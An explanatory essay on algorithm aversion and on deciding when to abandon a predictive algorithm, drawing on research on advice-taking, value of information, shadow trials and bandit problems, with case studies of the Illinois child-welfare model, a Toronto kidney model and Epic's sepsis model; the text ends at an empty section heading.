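# Judging whether an algorithm fits before rejecting it, and what algorithm aversion costs

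## What it means to abandon an algorithm too early

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as good, or to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. An algorithm here is any fixed or learned procedure that turns data into a forecast or recommendation, from a regression formula to a language model. The term spread after 2015, when Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even when the human forecaster was worse. Researchers have since also documented algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. People and organisations often abandon an algorithm before they know its fit, meaning how well it performs on their own cases, given their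 goals and the consequences of errors, compared with the person or method that would replace it.

Illinois's decision to drop a predictive model in 2017 shows how hard it can be to know whether abandoning an algorithm is a mistake. The state's Department of Children and Family Services used the model, Rapid Safety Feedback, to score children from 1 to 100 after an allegation of abuse. The model missed several children who later died. In December the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much", the Associated Press (2017) reported. The Chronicle of Social Change picked out two further reasons from the press coverage. Alerts had overwhelmed the caseworkers, and Walker's predecessor had awarded the contract without competitive bids.

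To judge the model, Walker needed to know more than which deaths it had missed. She needed to know what share of the children who later came to serious harm had received high scores, and what share her caseworkers would have picked out unaided. Two of the children who died, Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle, were under two years old. Investigators had already looked into both cases several times and referred the families to services, but this had not prevented the deaths either. The high scores were also hard to interpret. Department staff understood them to mean that about 4,100 children, some 2% of those assessed, had a 90% or greater probability of death or injury. Gizmodo reported that 369 children were at "100 percent". Taken literally, the scores implied that at least 3,690 children would die or be injured. The developer, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects, later said that a score only expressed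 how closely a child's file matched past cases of severe harm, and regretted having used the language of probability.

Reporters found data-entry errors in both children's files, neither of which contained information about siblings. Eckerd Connects replied that with accurate information the results would have been different. That may be true, but a model that needs clean records does not fit an agency that cannot supply them. However, Walker's department was already planning to change how it linked investigations. Rescoring some closed cases with corrected records would have shown whether the fault lay in the files or in the model, and it would probably have cost little compared with the contract. None of the reasons Walker gave in public rested on such a comparison. She may well have been right to leave, but the case for leaving was incomplete. *Predicting Harm, Managing Risk* (Shapiro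 and Snyder, 2025) has since turned the decision into a business-school case that asks students to weigh the harms and benefits of being right and wrong.

### Four ways of not using an algorithm

Walker abandoned the algorithm, meaning the department stopped consulting it for all future cases. In discussions of algorithm aversion, people often confuse this with milder acts. An agency that declines to buy such a tool refuses to try it, and so learns nothing about how well it works. A caseworker who sees a score of 95, visits the family and closes the case overrides one recommendation. The department still receives scores, and someone can check later whether the caseworker or the model was right. A caseworker who had put the risk at 20 and raises it to 30 after seeing the 95 gives the advice little weight, which is a matter of degree. Evidence about one of these acts is poor evidence about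 another, since someone may override an algorithm every week for years without ever considering abandoning it.

People can also abandon an algorithm without being averse to algorithms. In *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026), hospital technology chiefs described tools they were dropping because patients ignored them or because Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, had made them redundant. They could have made these decisions without distrusting the tools for being algorithms.

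A decision maker abandons an algorithm too early when what she already knows favours keeping it, or when she could easily have learned something that would have changed her mind but did not try. How much effort she should make to learn more depends on how many decisions remain and how serious an error would be. The definition does not depend on how the algorithm performs afterwards. If she drops it after a fair test, she has not left too early, even if it goes on to do well elsewhere. Quitting after one bad forecast is premature even if the algorithm was in fact no good, since good and bad algorithms alike make occasional errors.

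Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, China, had used an AI app for about a year and had come to trust it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese farmer trusted AI advice successfuly for a year* (2026). In 2026 he followed its recipe for weeds and pests without asking an agricultural expert, and killed the sesame seedlings on nearly 25 acres. Suppose he deleted the app the next day. Whether that would be too early is hard to judge. A year of useful answers counts in the app's favour, but fit also depends on how much damage its errors do, and one error like this can outweigh many good answers. It would probably be more sensible for Wu to keep the app for questions where a mistake would do little harm and have somebody check any chemical before it goes on a field. If he could do that, deleting the app would be premature.

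### Measuring how far people follow advice

Laboratory studies mostly deal with the smaller acts, and they have two common ways of scoring them. For numerical estimates, researchers ask for a first estimate, show the advice and ask for a final one. They then compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. A participant who first guesses 143 pounds, receives the advice "163 pounds" and settles on 152 has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, so her weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. If she had settled on 149, it would have been 6/20, or 0.30. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the denominator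 is then zero. This is appropriate, since someone who already agreed with the advice has not shown how she responds to it.

Where the answer is simply right or wrong, researchers sort each decision into one of four outcomes.

| | Decision maker follows the advice | Decision maker rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Correct use | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is incorrect** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

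Wu's sesame field belongs in the over-reliance cell. The table is useful for counting errors, but it shows less about the decision maker than it seems to. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about ten scored people only by whether their final answer was right. Under that scoring, a person who was right at first, received correct advice and kept her answer counts as relying appropriately, although she might not have read the advice. A person who was wrong at first, received the same wrong answer as advice and stayed wrong counts as over-relying. Another ten or so studies use a stricter method, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. It counts only cases where either the first answer or the advice was right and the other was wrong, so the final answer shows which of the two the person chose.

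Even the stricter method relies on hindsight. It counts any rejection of a correct recommendation as under-reliance, even if the person had good reason to doubt the recommendation at the time. Repeated rejections of this kind are a reason to examine how someone uses an algorithm, but they are far from proof that the person was unreasonable.

### Where the question came from

Giving up on an algorithm too early matters because algorithms often do better than people. The evidence for this goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. The formulas were simple, usually a regression equation with a few variables or a tally of factors for and against. Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for including them were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or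 better, according to passages from his book copied in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

One of the studies compared fourteen counsellors with an equation in forecasting the first-year grades of 543 college students. The equation used two variables, a test score and rank in high school. The counsellors had both of these, plus further tests and an interview of at least 45 minutes with each student. Eleven of them did worse than the equation, and the other three beat it by margins too small to be significant. Counsellors who knew the equation's forecast before making their own tended to do worse than if they had copied it, though this result was borderline.

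Meehl cautioned that nobody knew how skilled the clinicians were, that some researchers had tested their formula on the same people they had used to fit it, and that nearly all the studies concerned just three kinds of outcome: success in training or schooling, reoffending, and recovery from a major psychosis. Later work mostly supported his conclusions. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), is a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour, 136 of them by Meehl's account. It found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially beat clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

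In more than half of the comparisons, the formula had no substantial advantage, so a decision maker who knows only the average has a reason to try an algorithm but doesn't know whether it suits her own cases. The results also come from regression equations and actuarial tables, so we can't use them to predict how well a language model will do at a task that nobody has scored.

Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight if they believed that an algorithm, rather than other people, had produced it. This contradicted the view, common for decades, that experts and people in general resisted algorithmic advice. In one experiment, participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph. They all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of people in an earlier study and only a pound off the true weight. Participants gave this advice an average weighting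 of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people. The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The team asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and they expected the opposite.

The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was a participant's own judgment. In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, and were told that the algorithm was a statistical model built by transport analysts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment. National security professionals discounted advice from every source, and when given algorithmic advice, they made less accurate forecasts than lay people did.

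People can also favour algorithms and still use them too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human adviser was one person picked at random. Logg and colleagues calculated that participants should have moved all the way to the algorithm's estimate and halfway to the person's. They moved 0.34 and 0.24 of the way. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell further short of the weight it deserved. None of them had yet seen the algorithm make a mistake, so the results are consistent with those of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose 2015 paper studied what people do after watching an algorithm err. Logg and colleagues complain, with reason, that other authors cite that paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

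### A loose term

Researchers have since used "algorithm aversion" more broadly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was correct. They defined automation bias as following incorrect AI advice, which happened in 9.0% of the nine-country group's trials and 3.9% of the cadets'. They defined algorithm aversion as rejecting correct AI advice, which happened in 45.1% and 44.4% respectively.

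These percentages are shares of all the easier AI trials, including those in which the advice was wrong, so they don't show that nearly half of all good advice was wasted. If about half of the recommendations were correct, as random assignment suggests, participants "rejected" roughly nine in ten of the correct ones. That rate is hard to believe if "rejected" has its ordinary meaning, so the study probably counted advice as followed only when participants changed their answers. The paper describes a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer, but its totals match the number of all easier AI trials. The aversion figure therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

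The figure also lacks a human comparison. Across the whole experiment, cadets switched at a rate of 0.065 after AI advice and 0.061 after advice from a human analyst, while the public's rates were 0.121 and 0.111. Neither group switched less often after AI advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Cadets did respond to information about quality. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing (0.085 against 0.046), while the public barely distinguished between the two.

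## When leaving an algorithm pays

A decision maker should leave an algorithm when two conditions both hold. First, given the evidence so far, she expects following the algorithm to do more harm than using the comparator, which is whatever would decide without the algorithm, usually her own judgment. Second, she expects to lose more from a further trial than she would gain from it. If the first condition holds but she could learn more with little loss, she should keep testing the algorithm, if possible without acting on its advice.

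The harm to compare is the expected loss, which is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by the damage it does, summed over all kinds. If every error does the same damage, comparing error rates is enough.

### How much one error should count

Suppose an algorithm is either good, with a 20% error rate, or poor, with a 40% error rate. The decision maker errs 30% of the time on her own. At first she thinks there is an 80% chance that the algorithm is good, perhaps because it did well in a similar setting. Its expected error rate is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%, which is lower than her own, so she follows it.

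The algorithm's first recommendation is wrong. A poor algorithm errs twice as often as a good one, so by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each error halves the odds that this one is good. The odds start at 4 to 1 and fall to 2 to 1 after the first error, 1 to 1 after a second, and 1 to 2 after a third.

| Errors in a row | Chance that the algorithm is good | Algorithm's expected error rate | Decision maker's error rate |
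|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 24% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 26.7% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 33% | 33.3% | 30% |

After one error, she should still follow the algorithm. After two, both choices are equally good, and after three, she would do better on her own if she could learn nothing more. A start that bad has a probability of only about 2%, and even then the algorithm still has a one-in-three chance of being good.

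Correct recommendations count too, though each counts for less than an error. A good algorithm is right 80% of the time and a poor one 60%, so a correct recommendation multiplies the odds that the algorithm is good by 4/3, and it takes two or three of them to cancel an error. If the algorithm makes three errors in its first ten cases, the odds fall only from 4 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1. Someone who remembered only the errors would put them at 1 to 2.

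Some errors are more informative than others. Suppose half the cases are easy, with error rates of 5% for a good algorithm and 30% for a poor one, and half are hard, with rates of 35% and 50%. The averages are still 20% and 40%. But an error on an easy case cuts the odds that the algorithm is good from 4:1 to 2:3, which is enough to change the choice on its own, while an error on a hard case only cuts them to 2.8:1. People seem to reason this way. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that Raux and Dreyfuss found people gave lower estimates of accuracy after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task.

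Errors that share a cause are also weaker evidence about an algorithm than the same number of independent errors. If missing information about siblings explains why the Illinois model missed both Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle, the two misses are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

Real people update their beliefs less consistently than this. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. On average, their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the reports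 did not change at all after feedback, while those that did change moved by nearly the full Bayesian amount. Some of the unchanged reports may hide small changes in belief or reflect rounding. Reports were more likely to change when the result was further from what the participant expected, and for anyone who thinks an algorithm is usually right, the surprising results are its errors. A person who updates correctly after errors but doesn't update after successes will stop using the algorithm too soon.

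### What more evidence is worth

After three errors in a row, the decision maker would rather rely on herself. With 200 decisions ahead, she expects to make 60 errors. Suppose somebody could tell her for certain whether the algorithm was good. There is one chance in three that it is, in which case she would go back to it and make 40 errors instead. Otherwise she would carry on as she was. The information would therefore save her 1/3 × 0.1 × 200, or about 6.7 errors on average. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information:

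value of perfect information = expected result of choosing after learning the truth − expected result of choosing now

No test can be worth more than this, because a test can at best reveal the truth. In the example, certainty would prevent 4 errors if she gained it before the algorithm's first recommendation, 6.7 if she gained it after one error and 10 after two. A test is therefore worth most when the algorithm and the decision maker look equally good, which is also when she may be most tempted to settle the matter by quitting.

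Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, calculated such a figure for a real medical decision. Doctors could use a regression model to choose which heart-attack patients should have more aggressive treatment, or they could treat everyone. They assumed that treatment was justified above a 2% risk of death within 30 days, which means accepting up to 49 unnecessary treatments to reach one patient who would otherwise go untreated and die. In a sample of 500 patients, the model did slightly better than treating everyone, by the equivalent of reaching two more such patients per 1,000 decisions. There was still a 24% chance that treating everyone was the better policy.

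Removing that doubt would be worth half a patient per 1,000 decisions. Sadatsafavi and colleagues multiplied this by the 800,000 or so heart attacks in the United States each year and got 400 patients a year, which would easily justify a larger study. A single hospital that sees 400 heart attacks a year would gain one patient every five years. With the same model and the same doubt about it, a national panel should pay for more evidence, but the hospital probably should not, at least on its own.

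Tests are rarely perfect, so it helps to know how much a test of a given size is worth. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) provides methods for computing this for medical risk models. In the running example, after three errors, the decision maker makes the next 30 decisions herself and records what the algorithm would have advised. If that advice is wrong eight times or fewer, she goes back to the algorithm for the remaining 170. A good algorithm passes this test 87% of the time and a poor one 9% of the time. The plan saves about 3.9 errors on average, more than half of what she would save if she knew for certain whether the algorithm was good.

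### Checking the advice without acting on it

That plan is a shadow trial, in which someone records and scores the algorithm's recommendations but nobody acts on them. A hospital can run one easily when it will see the outcome whatever its staff do. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a model for six months in 2024 that predicted how long heart patients would stay. Clinicians did not see the predictions, which covered 1,052 admissions, and the researchers compared them with the actual stays. Shadow trials can also be easier to approve. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hospital governance teams in Britain's National Health Service could approve a trial of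 X-ray software as a service evaluation because it did not change the existing workflow.

A shadow trial in Toronto shows how much a bad early record can mislead. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (*The silent trial*, 2022) built a deep-learning model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On held-out data, the model scored 0.90 on a common measure of accuracy, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery above one that does not. When the team ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the score fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen cut-off.

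The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, so the team first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which raised the score to 0.51. Then they noticed that the training images were JPEGs and many of the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 on a second group of patients. Clinicians following the model's advice in August would have had very good reason to stop, and stopping would not have harmed any patients. But if the hospital had also discarded the model, it would have lost a useful tool because of a difference in file format.

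In the Toronto trial, as in many shadow trials, researchers scored the model against clinicians' decisions. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. Such a trial can show that a model agrees with good clinicians, but it can hardly show that the model is better. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the site. A decision maker needs that check to compare the algorithm's judgment with her own.

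According to a familiar theorem in decision theory, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, provided that gathering it does not change the payoffs. The philosopher Pruss (2026) imagines someone who may bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol. Starting the engine to read the gauge is free, but it burns some of the petrol and makes the bet worse. A trial of an algorithm can go wrong in a similar way. If caseworkers see the scores during the trial, their own judgment may shift towards them, and the trial then no longer compares the algorithm with their unaided judgment. Hiding the scores from caseworkers avoids this.

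### When only advice that people follow can be scored

Some recommendations can't be evaluated without following them. If a patient receives one treatment, we don't see how she would have done on the other. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses medical treatment to illustrate bandit feedback, where a decision maker sees only the result of the action she took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler choosing between two machines with unknown odds faces the exploration problem, because she can learn about a machine only by playing it, and the money she spends on learning can't go into the machine that looks better. A shadow trial avoids this conflict because the decision maker learns about the algorithm while using whichever option she currently prefers.

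Suppose that in the running example she has to follow the algorithm in order to score it. After three errors in a row, she expects it to err 33.3% of the time against her 30%, so following it for 30 more cases would add one error on average. This lowers the saving from the trial from 3.9 errors to 2.9. With 200 decisions ahead, following an algorithm she believes is slightly worse than herself is still better than leaving it for good, because it may turn out to be better and she would have many decisions left to benefit from it. After a fourth error in a row, the same plan would add slightly more errors than it saved, while a shadow trial would still save about 1.7.

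In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) examined a simple rule of staying after a success and switching after a failure when choosing between two options with unknown success rates. The rule is better than choosing at random, but not by much if both options are fairly good. If the algorithm is right 80% of the time and the decision maker 70%, his formula gives a long-run success rate of 76%, compared with 75% for choosing at random. Over 200 decisions, someone who left the algorithm after each of its errors and returned to it after each of her own would make about 48 errors, compared with 40 if she had stuck with the algorithm. The rule does badly because it uses only the latest result.

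A better rule uses the algorithm's whole record and the number of cases remaining. Chernoff (1967), in *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, considered doctors with a fixed number of patients to treat, a standard drug with a known success rate, and a new drug they know almost nothing about. They should use the new drug until its success rate falls below the standard drug's by a certain margin, which starts wide and shrinks to zero as the patients run out. Suppose a decision maker has 200 cases in all, and the alternative to the algorithm errs 30% of the time. By Chernoff's approximation, she should abandon the algorithm if it has made at least nine errors after 20 cases, or at least 33 after 100. If it fails every time from the start, she should abandon it after four or five cases. These figures are rough, as Chernoff warned for small samples, and they assume that she starts with no particular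 opinion of the algorithm.

With 10,000 cases ahead instead of 200, the number of straight failures needed rises only to about eight, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of cases. Few people know how many decisions they will make before a new version or a rival product arrives, but a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten hardly changes the advice. Chernoff was more troubled by the ethics. He found it hard to imagine a reasonable experiment in which nobody ever received a treatment that looked inferior at the time, and he thought one had to be ready to try a new drug again even if it failed on the first patient. A gambler who explores risks her own money, but in a hospital or a child-welfare agency the risk falls on other people, which is a strong reason to prefer a shadow trial wherever one is possible.

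The statistician John Gittins found a way to calculate the value of exploring. *Gittins Allocation Indices* explains that his index combines an option's expected reward, given its record so far, with the value of what another try would reveal. *Gittens Index* (2019) lists some values from his 1979 paper, calculated with a discount of 75%. An option with one success and one failure has an index of 0.62, while one with three successes and three failures has an index of 0.56, though both have succeeded half the time. A decision maker whose alternative reliably succeeds 60% of the time should therefore try the first option again but drop the second.

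Once she has left the algorithm for a good reason, she should normally stay away. In *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, Berry and Fristedt (1979) proved that under a broad set of conditions, if the known option is the best choice now, it remains the best choice afterwards. Using the known option teaches her nothing about the algorithm, so she has no reason to change her opinion of it, and fewer cases remain in which learning more could help. Outside news can change this, such as a new version from the supplier or published results from another hospital. But if leaving was a mistake, staying away also keeps her from seeing the results that would have corrected her, a bias that psychologists call the hot stove effect.

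### Deciding in advance when to stop

People usually check an algorithm's record as it builds up, which can mislead them. Robbins showed that an experimenter who applies an ordinary significance test after every observation, and can stop at any time, is sure to get a "significant" result eventually, even when there is no difference. He added that this need not involve deceit, since the experimenter and the statistician "are often the same person". A manager who dislikes a tool and checks its figures every Friday will eventually find that it looks worse than her staff.

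Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, offered a remedy. Before starting, the decision maker chooses how often she is willing to be wrong in each direction. After each case, she updates the ratio of the results' probability if the algorithm is good to their probability if it is poor, and she stops when the ratio crosses a limit. If she accepts a 5% risk of error either way, the limits in the running example are about 19 to 1 for or against the algorithm. Five errors or eleven correct recommendations in a row would end the test. With a mixed record, it would take roughly 30 cases on average, compared with over 50 for a test of fixed size. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer cases on average. The gap between the algorithm and the comparator is wide in this example, and a real comparison would take more cases if the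 two were closer.

Wald's results also put an upper limit on how often an impatient decision maker will abandon a good algorithm. Suppose she starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the algorithm is good and leaves as soon as they fall to even, without weighing what she might still learn. The odds fall that far only if the algorithm's record is at least four times as probable from a poor algorithm as from a good one. A good algorithm has at most one chance in four of ever producing such a record, so she could abandon up to a quarter of the good algorithms she tries.

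An organisation can limit the temptation by fixing the dates on which it will reconsider. *The Challenger* (2025) analyses a firm that has a working model and is testing a new one that uses an additional data source. At each review the firm can switch to the new model, discard it or keep testing. Frequent reviews shorten the delay before a good switch but require more retraining and checking. Spacing reviews increasingly far apart, for instance after 100, 200, 400 and 800 cases, loses little if the new model improves along the kind of learning curve the paper assumes. This spacing suits models that are still learning, because their early errors are a weaker guide to later performance. It is unclear whether many organisations plan their reviews this way. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after deployment, found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor,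 adapt and retire their models.

### Leaving without a test

Testing an algorithm is pointless if no result could change the decision. Suppose each of the algorithm's errors did one and a half times as much damage as one of the decision maker's own. Even a good algorithm, with a 20% error rate, would then do as much harm as she does with a 30% error rate, so she might as well leave it without testing. Testing is also pointless if the algorithm is already known not to fit. If Beverly Walker had known that her department in Illinois could never supply the records the model needed, she could have dropped it for that reason alone.

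The number of decisions left can also determine whether a test is worthwhile. With 20 left instead of 200, knowing for certain after three errors whether to leave the algorithm would save an average of two thirds of one error, and hardly any test costs less than that. With 200 left and a cost of $100 per error, certainty would be worth $667 and the 30-case shadow trial about $387, or $13 a case. If an expert needs an hour to establish the right answer in each case, the trial would cost more than it is worth, and the decision maker should skip it and go with her current best guess.

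Severe or irreversible harm is a reason to refuse a trial in which people act on the advice. The sums above count one disaster as equal to many small losses with the same total, and few people would accept that for deaths or bankruptcy. But the risk often comes from the trial's size, and a smaller one may be safe. Wu, the farmer in Chuzhou, could have sprayed a single row of sesame before treating the rest. A shadow trial or a test on closed cases puts nobody at risk, so possible harm is no reason to refuse those. Walker's department had assessed some 200,000 children, and with lives at stake, even a small chance of improving on her caseworkers' decisions would have justified the work of rescoring old files.

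Everything so far has assumed an 80% chance that the algorithm is good, which is often too high. Even in the studies Grove and colleagues gathered, formal methods had a substantial advantage less than half the time. The starting figure should be low when only the developer has tested the algorithm, when the cases or records differ from those it was built on, or when the supplier has changed the model since the last test. It should also be low when nobody has measured performance on the task, as often happens when people use a general-purpose language model for a new job. Official approval and wide use are weak substitutes for testing. A study by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, reported by HealthDay (2026), found that only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Kwong and colleagues point to the Epic Sepsis Model,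 which many hospitals had adopted before outside researchers found that it predicted sepsis poorly.

If the decision maker starts with a 20% chance that the algorithm is good, its expected error rate is 36%, and she should not follow it unless she has a reason to explore. Yet knowing whether the algorithm is good would save her 4 errors over the next 200 decisions, the same as when she started at 80%. Her doubts are therefore a reason to test the algorithm first by recording its answers without acting on them, but they do not make the trial less worthwhile.

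## Testing whether an algorithm suits the setting

The decision maker in the running example could always tell whether a recommendation was wrong, and she knew her own error rate. Most real users have to find out both, and they have to do it on their own cases, because a developer's accuracy figure describes the developer's cases. Epic's sepsis model shows how much an algorithm's accuracy can differ between the two sets of cases.

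Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a regression formula that scores hospital patients' risk of it every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC), the ranking measure from the Toronto kidney trial, of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing scores 0.50. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

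One bad result in Michigan did not show whether the model would work at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, built from decision trees, which each hospital can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. Currey and Tarabichi (2025) had also found an improvement in a single emergency department, where the AUC was 0.90 for the new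 version and 0.77 for the old. All four health systems had tuned the new version to their own patients, so these results don't establish how well it works untuned. A hospital that knew only the headline figures would also have several other things to check.

### What the algorithm predicts

An algorithm can be accurate about something its users don't care about. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic built the first version of its sepsis tool from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". A model with this target learns to find patients whom doctors have already found, so it can score well without being any help. Singh's complaint was about what Epic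 had chosen to predict, which he thought mattered little to a hospital or its patients, rather than about its calculations.

Experts define sepsis in different ways, and a model's measured performance depends on the definition used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, and scored its predictions against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.89 for the definition most used in research, 0.94 for the one used in hospital quality reports and 0.85 for the one used in public health statistics. At a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis was 11.4%, 6.8% and 5.9% respectively. The quality-report definition gave the highest AUC,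 but a smaller share of alerts were correct than under the research definition, because only 1.2% of patients met it, compared with 2.9%. A hospital should therefore choose its definition before it sees any results, so that it can't pick the one that supports what it already wanted to do.

The target also includes a time window. Wong and colleagues found that about 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis at some point in their stay. That rate may be good enough for a watchlist, but a nurse who expected each alert to mean sepsis within four hours would have had to check 69 alerts to find one such case.

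### Whether the cases are alike

An average can hide poor performance on the cases that matter. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department without being admitted. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and the model could easily tell most of them apart from the very ill. The AUC was 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants help with admitted patients.

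Dutta and colleagues also split the predictions by where the patient was at the time. For sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and the patients are hard to rank. Differences between hospitals in the four-system study fit this pattern. The model did worst at Michigan and at Oregon Health & Science University, two specialist centres that take the most complicated patients, and best at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland that mainly serves poorer patients.

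Such a difference between the cases an algorithm was trained on and the cases it is used on is called a distribution shift. Comparing the two groups by age, severity and how common the outcome is will catch many shifts, but some are harder to foresee. In Toronto, for example, nobody expected the file format of the ultrasound images to matter. A hospital therefore also needs to run the model on its own recent cases.

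### What the algorithm doesn't know

The second version of Epic's model gives unreliable scores in the first hour of a visit if the patient has not yet had a blood count, so Epic recommends ignoring those scores. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia but 30% at Michigan. The researchers then set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. At Michigan, that is only about 42% of all patients with sepsis. At a hospital with a slow laboratory, the model would likewise catch a smaller share of all sepsis patients, even if its published AUC were high.

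Human experts may also know things that the algorithm doesn't, and comparing error rates can't show whether they do. Suppose an outcome depends equally on a factor in the patient's file and on one that shows only in conversation. The algorithm uses the first factor precisely. The doctor sees both but weighs them crudely, so she makes more errors overall, even though what she learns in conversation would improve the algorithm's predictions.

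Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether doctors use information that is not in the patient's file. They pair patients whose recorded data are nearly the same, then swap the doctors' decisions within some of the pairs, chosen at random. If the doctors relied only on the file, the swaps should not, on average, change how well the decisions fit the outcomes. The researchers repeat the swapping many times and count how often the shuffled decisions fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones. If this happens in only two of 100 rounds, the doctors very probably knew something that was not on file.

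They tried the test on emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors at picking out who needed to stay in hospital, but the doctors' decisions contained information that the score lacked. A hospital in this position has good reason to combine the two rather than drop either. However, real patients seldom have identical records, and if the pairs are matched too loosely, recorded differences can be mistaken for knowledge that only the doctors have. A positive result also doesn't show how much the doctors know or when to trust them over the score.

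### Probabilities and thresholds

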